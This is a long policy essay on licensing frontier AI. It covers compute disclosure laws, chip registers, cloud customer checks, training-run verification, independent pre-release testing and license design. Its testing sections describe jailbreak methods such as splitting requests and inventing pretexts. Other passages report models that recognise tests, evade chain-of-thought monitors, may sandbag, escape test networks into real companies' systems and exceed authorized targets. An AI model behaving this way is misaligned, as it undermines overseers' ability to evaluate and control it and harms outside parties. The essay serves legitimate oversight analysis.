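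The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closer to a register of developers. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a license because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and the act sets no safety test. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps add notices of training runs.

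| | Commerce draft rule | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filing | Quarterly, up to six months before training | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to | At release | Before a large developer develops or operates a model in the state |
| Compute | Whether the run exceeds 10^26 | Estimate and method | Not required | Not required |
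| Hardware | Location and speed of large clusters | No cluster report | Not required | Not required |
| Security of the weights | Details on request | Separate duty | General practices, from large developers | General practices, from large developers |
| Test results | Red-teaming results on request | Separate duty | Summaries at release, from large developers | Summaries at release, from large developers |
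| Main reader | Commerce Department, in confidence | European Commission | The public | The public, and a state office for the disclosure statement |

Only the first two are much use to a regulator that wants to act before training, and all four depend on the developer's honesty. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer or model is covered.

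### A register of chips

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the material it holds. The closest equivalent to that material in AI is the chips, and a register would list each one by serial number and owner. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could build such a register. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. Governments would count the chips there, track them through packaging to the first buyer, and update the register whenever an owner resold or scrapped one.

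Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. They would not have to see many. If 5 percent of a buyer's chips have gone, the probability that 59 random checks find at least one missing is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

and this is nearly the same whether the buyer has 5,000 chips or 500,000.

A register of AI chips started now would miss many that have already been sold. Shavit noted that companies had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. These older chips will matter less as newer ones overtake them. Even for the chips it listed, the register would show who owns them but not who is using them or for what.

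Neither state law sets up a register, and no government appears to run one that tracks individual AI chips. Officials have to rely on export licenses and manufacturers' sales records.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose requiring the companies that rent them out to identify their customers, as banks already must.

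Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can put an upper limit on a customer's operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. Reaching 10^26 therefore takes at least

10^26 / (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

and the provider could begin its checks before a customer got that far. Northmere's run, at 40 percent of peak, would take about 139 million.

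The provider would verify the customer's registration, its directors, and anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the compute was for, keep records and watch for changes in use. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more compute than leading models need. If the law required a license to train, the provider could ask to see it before switching on the chips. It could also cut off a customer at any point, whereas a seller cannot recall an exported chip.

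The stated purpose is the hardest thing to check. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take a lot of computing power, and some providers sell services that prevent them from seeing the data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, the way the chips are networked and the hours used, all of which the provider knows from the order. These details might distinguish most training from most other work, but Egan and Heim call for more research.

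Reporting rules could also be evaded or go unenforced, as happened in banking. Some bank customers split up their transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting threshold, and a cloud customer might try something similar. Providers could share information to catch this, though antitrust law may restrict them. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

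Egan and Heim found in 2023 that US cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers before selling them advanced AI compute, and the California and New York laws did not create one. Customer checks would also not cover some of the largest developers, which train on their own chips. Egan and Heim think these companies might monitor themselves and keep the same records, but those records would not be an independent check.

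### The Megaspeed case

Congress is investigating whether some of the Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, went to China. The case gives some idea of how well governments can trace chips today. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two House committees questioned Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang for 11 hours in a closed interview on December 1.

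Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. That admission concerns Nvidia chips in general, but diversion through Megaspeed is still an allegation. Open Magazine's *Nvidia under fire* (2026) describes the alleged diversion as the subject of the House inquiry.

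The committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how Nvidia had vetted the company. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for the sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily, since the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent a formal letter requiring a license to sell to it. Members of both parties now want to know whether officials ever told Nvidia about their suspicions.

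Eighteen months after the sales stopped, Congress is still trying to find out where the chips went, even though they came from one manufacturer that keeps sales records. With a register, inspectors could have checked whether particular chips had moved, if the country housing them agreed. Inspections would not have shown who was using the chips, because a cloud company can rent them to a customer in China without shipping anything. Only customer checks would detect that.

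The case is a bigger problem for an international agreement than for a domestic license, because court orders don't apply abroad and a regulator must then rely on promises that are hard to check. In January 2026, the United States approved sales of some Nvidia chips to China on conditions that capped the volume at half of US sales and barred military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Sales records are enough to check the cap, but they don't show how a buyer uses the chips.

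### Finding and inspecting data centers

A large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, draws around 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. Northmere's 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, which a power company and anyone with satellite pictures would notice. A run of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would take 470,000 of these chips and about 660 megawatts if it also lasted 58 days. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but such a site would still be easy to notice.

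Power use is much less helpful for detecting training runs at the EU's threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same 58 days needs only 5,000 H100s and about 7 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data center. Outside observers can therefore find sites able to train the largest models, but not every site where a run could cross a legal threshold.

Inspectors would need to examine the chips to learn what a site is computing. Shavit describes a visit in which inspectors match a chip's serial number to the register, read its activity log and look for signs of tampering. The owner could instead send the chosen servers to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the owner's building.

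### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

The activity log is the most original part of Shavit's proposal, which is meant to show whether a declared run is the one that took place. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The developer keeps the copy. The chip stores a hash, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the copy.
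2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, consisting of the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights from various points in the training.
3. An inspector reads the hashes on a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The inspector picks a few short stretches of the transcript and repeats the training, starting from one saved copy of the weights. The result should closely match the next saved copy, though not perfectly, because hardware adds small errors.
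5. If the transcript holds up, the inspector uses it to work out the compute and compares the total with the declaration.

Northmere could not pass off its run as a small one, because the weights on the chips would not match the transcript of a small run. The inspector would repeat only short stretches of the training, so it would not need to carry out a second full run.

The sample can be small for the same reason as before. If a run used a share q of the owner's chips, and each of those chips has a probability v of having logged the run, the number of chips to inspect for a probability p of catching it is

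n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qv)

Shavit assumes that each chip logs once every ten days on average, so the chance that it logs at least once in a month, v, is 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run that used a tenth of the chips, an inspector must examine 24 chips. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the limit, because weights logged before a run reaches the limit don't show that it went over.

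Inspecting chips worldwide would take more work, but not an unreasonable amount. Shavit supposes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end would then take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the run. A regulator that lowered its threshold tenfold to keep up with better training methods would therefore need about ten times as many inspections.

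These estimates assume that the rest of the scheme works, and Shavit acknowledges that parts of it don't yet. Researchers had already found ways to fake the simpler training records that the idea is based on. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and there was no reliable way to exempt that work without exempting some chips altogether. Many existing chips lack the security features the logs require.

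Reinforcement learning makes declarations even harder to check. One defense against a forged training transcript is to have the developer commit to its training data before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own data during the run, and Shavit did not see an obvious way to extend the defense to this case. The gap matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

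The scheme is less useful for licensing because, in its basic form, it catches a violation up to a month after training ends, when the developer already has the weights. Shavit proposes sampling continuously and setting the alarm at a fraction of the legal limit, which again means more inspections. No law in force uses the scheme, and it's best treated as a research program. Notices, export licenses and sales records are already in use, and customer checks and a register of new chips could follow without scientific advances.

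### Trade secrets, surveillance and decentralized training

Developers object that a regulator would hold their secrets. This is a weak objection to a short notice giving the size and dates of a run, since a rival would gain little from it. The Commerce draft would have collected much more. One department would have held the cluster locations and security measures of every leading American developer, information the department itself called "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store. Confidentiality rules prevent publication but not theft. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive details at the company and taking no copies. Shavit goes further and proposes that inspectors check transcripts on an isolated cluster of computers that both sides trust, without seeing the data themselves. Shavit acknowledges that such a cluster may be difficult to build.

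The surveillance objection is mostly about cloud customers. Egan and Heim's checks need no access to code or data. Egan and Heim would have started at the level of GPT-4, where they expected the checks to affect only a handful of customers. But the provider would collect directors' home addresses and nationalities, and ties to a "country of concern" would make a report to the government more likely. An honest company could come under suspicion because of where its founders studied or who sits on its board. It would help to give customers a right to see and contest reports, and to keep the threshold high, because a low one would subject ordinary businesses to routine monitoring.

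Decentralized training, which spreads a run over many sites, would weaken any check that relies on finding one enormous building, and customer checks would work only if providers compared their records. A chip register would be less affected, because it tracks chips wherever they are. For runs in which several owners each contribute a few chips, Shavit proposes treating all their chips as a single stock for sampling. This takes many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs. It also fails if developers can use ordinary consumer hardware, which the scheme excludes to avoid policing people's own computers. In 2023 the largest runs still needed specialized chips to avoid a heavy loss of efficiency. If that changes, a run could stay hidden at a size that now requires a data center, and a regulator would have to rely more on employees who report violations and on tests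 of the finished model.

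## Independent testing before release

A notice of a training run gives the regulator a compute figure but no evidence of what the finished model can do. If pre-release testing were mandatory, a government body or outside organization independent of the developer would examine the model before customers could use it. Developers already test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards, so many of the methods exist. A mandate would mainly change who runs the tests, how much access the testers have and whether the developer can ignore the results.

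### What evaluators would look for

An evaluator with only a few weeks has to choose among threats, and most proposals focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June 2026, lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a think-tank critique of the plan, points out that it leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination. Khan thinks a narrow list is easier to administer, but researchers have no accepted way to measure two items on OpenAI's list, loss of control and self-improvement.

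Cyber ability is the easiest to test. The evaluator gives the model software with a known flaw, or a simulated company network, and a program checks whether the model broke in. However, the model's training data may include the same flaw. OpenAI (2026) allowed for this with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by adding a test built from flaws from the previous three months.

Biological tests are less direct, because evaluators cannot let a model help make a real pathogen. They can ask it questions about laboratory problems that usually only specialists can answer, or give a harmless laboratory task to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one without. Such tests cover only parts of the work of making a weapon, so experts still have to estimate how much the model would help overall.

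Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's instructions and people cannot easily stop it. Tests for it measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do. In a "honeypot" test, for instance, the evaluator plants a forbidden shortcut in a very hard task and counts how often the model takes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran such a test on the model and had the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, run their own alignment tests. Alignment tests measure how far a model's behavior matches what its developer and users intend.

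### Levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as a customer would, with every filter running | Whether the model is unable to do something or only refuses |
| Unrestricted model | Measure ability on a copy without refusals or filters | What further training could add |
| Weights | Retrain the model as a thief could, and study its internal workings | What happened during training and in the company's own use |
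| Internal records | Read training data, test logs and incident reports, and question staff | Whatever the company did not record or keeps back |

A refusal at the public interface is weak evidence that a model is safe, since someone may later find a way around it. An evaluator therefore needs access to at least the unrestricted model to measure its abilities. Access to the weights matters most for open-weight models, which users will be able to retrain, and for models that thieves might target. Putting the weights on the evaluator's computers creates another copy that could be stolen, so it is usually safer for the evaluator to work on the developer's machines.

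Few outsiders have seen AI developers' internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the nonprofit METR equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

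### Eliciting ability and attacking safeguards

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance. The evaluator starts with the unrestricted copy and gives it the tools a competent attacker would have, such as a code editor and a network scanner. The evaluator then tries different instructions, allows long runs and many attempts, and, if it has the weights, trains the model on similar tasks. Scores usually rise during this process, so a test result is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A useful finding would include how much computing power the evaluator used and whether scores were still rising when it stopped.

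Red-teaming of safeguards uses the version that customers will get:

1. The evaluator collects harmful tasks that the unrestricted copy can do. If the model cannot do a task anyway, getting past its refusal proves nothing.
2. Testers try to get the customer version to do them. They reword requests, invent innocent reasons, split a task into harmless-looking pieces, or have another model generate thousands of variations. An attack that works is called a jailbreak.
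3. Specialists check whether the answers would really help an attacker.
4. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers repeat the old attacks and invent new ones.

A clean result is weaker than it looks. If all of *n* independent attacks fail, the true success rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attacks, p is about 1 percent. At that rate, someone who made 70 attempts would have an even chance of getting through. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, which the formula leaves out.

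Testing a model's capabilities and safeguards does not settle whether to release it. Without its production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the model anyway. That decision depended on the model's likely benefits, how well defenders had prepared and how much risk was acceptable. An evaluator can inform such a decision, but under a license the regulator would have to make it.

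### A 30-day review

Suppose Northmere finishes training its one-trillion-parameter model and submits it for a 30-day review. Under its voluntary review, the US government also asks developers for at most 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

- Day 1: Northmere hands over its own test results and two copies of the model, one as customers will get it and one without refusals or filters. The evaluator records a hash of each, so that nobody can swap the model unnoticed.
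- Days 2–3: The team writes down its tests and which results it would consider serious, before it has any results. Engineers check that the test network has no connection to the internet.
- Days 4–7: The unrestricted copy tries ten times to take over a simulated company network and fails every time.
- Days 8–10: With better tools and ten times the computing budget, it succeeds in three of ten attempts. Biologists on the team find that its advice would help a trained scientist but not a beginner.
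- Days 11–14: Twelve testers attack the customer version. By day 14 they have found that splitting a hacking request into pieces works in 60 of 2,000 attempts, and they tell Northmere the same day.
- Days 15–18: The model does 500 simulated office jobs. In five it does something it had no permission to do. In 350, its written reasoning mentions that the job might be a test.
- Day 19: Northmere reads the draft findings. It can correct errors and mark trade secrets, but cannot change the conclusions.
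- Days 20–24: Northmere retrains its filter.
- Days 25–27: The old attack no longer works, but three of 600 new ones do. The team also repeats some earlier tests, in case the fix changed something else.
- Days 28–30: The evaluator writes its finding and sends it to the regulator.

The testers would report that the model can sometimes take over the simulated network, that the filter stops about 99.5 percent of the attacks tried, and that the tests on office jobs were inconclusive. The regulator would then decide whether the model could be released.

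This schedule works only because Northmere could repair a filter in five days. If Northmere had to retrain the model, the evaluator would need to repeat most of the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may release the model after a set deadline even if the government has not finished testing, and the evaluator could not block release in any case. Khan concludes that the requirement would matter only to the extent that the testing agency could keep up.

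Rechecks have a modest precedent, though it involved a document rather than a model. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the revised March 3 version, and published both reviews.

### Who should do the testing

The developer knows its model best and can start testing months before release, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. Its tests can still be useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting plainly that the two models it released in November had become easier to jailbreak during development, a problem it partly corrected. But a developer that wanted to hide such a result could leave it out of its report.

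Hired auditors provide a second review, but the developer that hires them can replace them. Anthropic uses Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither hold equity in the developer nor depend on it financially. Independence also achieves little if the auditor has the wrong task. Khan notes that the yearly audit in OpenAI's plan would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

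The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organizations, which could lose their government licenses for being too lenient. Each developer would still hire its own verifier, though, and might prefer a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fee. Khan notes that a market of private assessors would have to start from scratch. Because there are only about five leading developers to examine, government testing could be quicker and more independent.

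Government institutes, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, can use classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private evaluator has. Khan points out that the US government still lacks the model access, the latest methods and much of the talent it needs. Officials would also need security clearances and agreements to share data between agencies. Government testers can also have conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists objects that in the US voluntary review, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the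 final decision.

Staff may be harder to find than money. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 just 75 days apart. If five developers each kept up that pace, evaluators would face about 24 reviews a year. At 30 days per review, two would usually be under way at once. If each review needed 20 people, which is only a guess, the two would require about 40 testers, more than METR's staff of about 35.

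The few people with the right skills also move between companies, evaluators and governments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. A ban on such moves would avoid some conflicts of interest but leave regulators with even fewer people to hire.

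### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of how much outside evaluators can now establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

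The reason for that verdict matters more to a licensing regulator than the verdict itself, because limited ability is a good reason to accept a model now but not a much stronger one later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring would probably limit the harm. The case for safety would have to rely more on these other arguments as models improve, but METR found them less convincing. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

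Jurkovic and colleagues at METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither.

A separate METR team had much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That comes to 27 or 28 person-weeks on one question at one company, and finishing it within a 30-day review would have taken six or seven people.

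In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

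The terms for METR's ongoing work are stricter on the company. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Under a license, it would be simpler to give the regulator the full text in confidence and publish a shorter version, much as Khan proposes for companies' own safety reports.

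In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Some of its staff have close social ties to company employees. According to Gyges, part of METR's funding comes through other organizations from investors in Anthropic. Gyges also says Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

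METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer, because even an impartial evaluator can do nothing once the company stops cooperating. A law that guaranteed access and public funding would deal with most of this objection, but not with the friendships.

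### Models that recognize a test

A safety test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call signs of such detection "evaluation awareness". Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, counting the mentions in its reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes tests.

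Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share *r* of ordinary jobs, recognizes a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The rate that the evaluator observes is then

observed rate = r × (1 − a)

Northmere's model broke the rules in five of 500 jobs, or 1 percent, and mentioned a possible test in 350, or 70 percent. If it broke the rules only in jobs it did not recognize as tests, its rate in ordinary use would depend on how many it recognized. The rate would be about 3.3 percent (5 / 150) if it recognized only the 350 it mentioned, and 20 percent (5 / 25) if it silently recognized more, for a total of 95 percent. The true rate could also be 1 percent, because a model that recognizes a test may behave no worse in real use. The evaluator cannot tell which rate is right from the test results alone.

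Ability tests have a related problem, because a lower score can mean either that a model has become less capable or that it underperformed on purpose. GPT-6.2's scores on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by simulating real work, as OpenAI did with the internal traffic of its coding agent. They can also study the model's internal workings, if they have its weights, and monitor it after release. None of these methods yet lets them reliably correct the score. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

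### When tests reached real systems

In several cases in 2026, models in cybersecurity tests escaped their test environments and entered the systems of real outside organizations. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an update to a book that warns of human extinction, date the first break-ins at other companies to July, about two months after OpenAI's agents had begun to get loose. Government testers can have such accidents too. The UK institute reported a related case during its own cyber testing, in which an Anthropic model manipulated people.

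These cases support outside testing because they exposed dangerous behavior that developers had not prevented. But the tests themselves did the damage, and a law that required more of them without rules on containment could cause more break-ins. Evaluators need a network that is physically unable to reach the outside world and someone watching who can stop the run, and they should be required to report escapes. Realism makes containment harder because a convincing test network looks like a real one. A model that mistakes a real company's computers for part of the exercise may attack them, so believing that it is in a test can make its behavior worse as well as better.

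OpenAI later built a test to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. The large difference suggests a real improvement, at least in situations like the test. The zero is less conclusive, because if there were 100 trials, for example, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, even if the model had not recognized that it was being tested. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

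### The missing pass mark

A release license needs a standard for granting or refusing it, and critics argue that the science cannot supply one. Anthropic's June 2026 plan would let the US government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, so somebody must define failure. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its duties depend. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature.

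METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how a numerical pass mark could go wrong. Suppose a law required special approval once a company was improving its models at more than twice its earlier rate. On one benchmark index, METR estimated Anthropic's rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, so whether Anthropic needed approval would depend on the analyst's choices. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A rule based on that threshold might have stopped models that both METR and Anthropic considered low-risk.

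Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. A law that named particular tests would soon need to be updated with new ones.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a review is useful if it finds gross dangers and requires the developer to fix them before release, even if it cannot prove the model safe. An evaluator that had found GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its authorized target in nearly half of trials could have demanded changes without an exact pass mark. The same commentary describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. An outside inspector who checked whether the classifiers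 were running might have found it much sooner.

This reply is convincing for faults that are easy to recognize once somebody looks. It is strongest for cyber and biological misuse, where a regulator could set a standard for safeguards even without agreement on a safe level of ability. The regulator might require that no attack known to the evaluator still works on the version released to customers, and that the developer blocks new attacks within days. The reply is much weaker for loss of control, because the most dangerous model might be one that passes every test.

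Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model will not escape control, METR's review suggests that no company could do so with confidence for a highly capable model, and an honest regulator would have to refuse a license. If the regulator must instead show a danger before refusing, licensing can start with existing tests, but it will let through any model whose faults the evaluators miss.

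## The license: what must be approved, by whom and when

Test results stop a model only if a law attaches a decision to them. A license puts that decision first and makes the developer wait for it. Two proposals can both use the word and still have little in common, because the drafters of a licensing law have to make five choices:

- the act that needs approval, which may be training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it or exporting its weights
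- the standard that the model or its developer must meet
- the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is unclear
- the conditions that come with an approval
- the effect of a refusal, and the grounds for withdrawing a license later.

### Training, internal use or release

If Northmere, the hypothetical company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, needs a license to train, the regulator has to decide before there is a model to test. It can check how well the company guards its weights, how its previous model did in tests, and the loss predicted from small trial runs. None of this shows which dangerous abilities the new model will have. A license to train therefore works best as a judgment of whether the developer can keep out thieves, halt the run and give evaluators access. Its advantage is that the regulator makes this judgment before there is a model that could be stolen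 or escape.

When a company applies for a license to release a model, the model already exists, so evaluators can test it. The trigger is also easy to define, because a company knows when it starts selling access. But a release license does not cover internal use. Suppose Northmere finishes training a model at the end of July, gives it to its engineers in August and applies for a license in November. For three months, the model can write the company's code and help design its successor without a license. If it doubles the pace of research, Northmere will do six months' work in that time.

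A license required only for release would not cover models kept for internal use, and this gap already matters. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A release license would make that option more attractive, because companies could avoid its requirements by not releasing a model.

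If the regulator refuses to license a model because it might evade human control, the model stays with the company, where it may have access to source code, other models and the computers that train them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A release license is a good way to limit misuse, which grows with the number of users, but a poor way to prevent loss of control, which can begin while only the developer's staff are using the model.

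A license for internal use would close the gap, but it is harder to write because a company has to run a model to test it, and engineers start using early versions before training ends. One workable rule would let the developer run the model freely in a sealed test environment and require approval before the model gets access to the company's code, training systems or the internet. Inspectors would then need a way to check which systems the model can reach, and much of that evidence would come from the company's own records.

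Exporting weights is a separate act. Northmere exports its weights if it copies them to a data center overseas. It can sell access abroad without exporting them, because customers who send requests to its servers never receive the weights.

### What the developer must show

A standard can be specific, such as a requirement that no attack known to the evaluator still works on the customer version. It can be relative, requiring a new model to be no more dangerous than those already on sale, though one bad release would then lower the standard for everyone. It can also require weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

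The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of three bills discussed below, takes the last approach. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the private organizations that check developers would ask whether precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the simplest form of that test, a model passes if

p × L < B

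where p is the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and B the model's benefits. If Northmere's model would bring benefits worth $40 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as p is below 4 percent. Many people would find a 3 percent chance of such a disaster unacceptable, especially since Northmere and its customers would collect most of the benefits while other people bore much of the loss. The test also lets a developer take more risk if its model is more useful.

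The burden of proof can matter more than the limit itself. Suppose evaluators can say only that p is between 1 and 10 percent, a range that runs from well below the limit to well above it. Northmere can't prove that its model passes and the regulator can't prove that it fails, so the result depends on which of them has to prove its case. For loss of control, the evidence is likely to stay this vague for some time.

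### Conditions, refusal and withdrawal

Most licenses would probably come with conditions. A regulator could let Northmere release its model to the public but require it to limit the hacking abilities to vetted security firms. It could require a minimum level of protection for the weights, reports of serious incidents within days, and new tests after a major update. A license could also expire after a year, so the company would have to show that its safeguards still work against newer attacks.

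Updates are hard to license. If every new version needs its own license, the queue grows quickly, and small fixes wait along with large changes. If the license covers all later versions, a company can get a weak model approved and then improve it without another review. A sensible rule would exempt minor updates, but somebody has to define "minor", and training compute is a poor guide because fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's protections.

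If the regulator refuses a license, it should give reasons and allow an appeal. Otherwise the developer cannot tell what to fix, and officials can reject a company because they dislike it. Withdrawing a license is more disruptive than refusing one, because hospitals, banks and software firms may already depend on the model. The regulator could reduce the disruption by letting existing customers keep using the model for a limited period, unless the danger is immediate. The developer still has the weights even after a complete withdrawal, so its duty to guard them has to continue.

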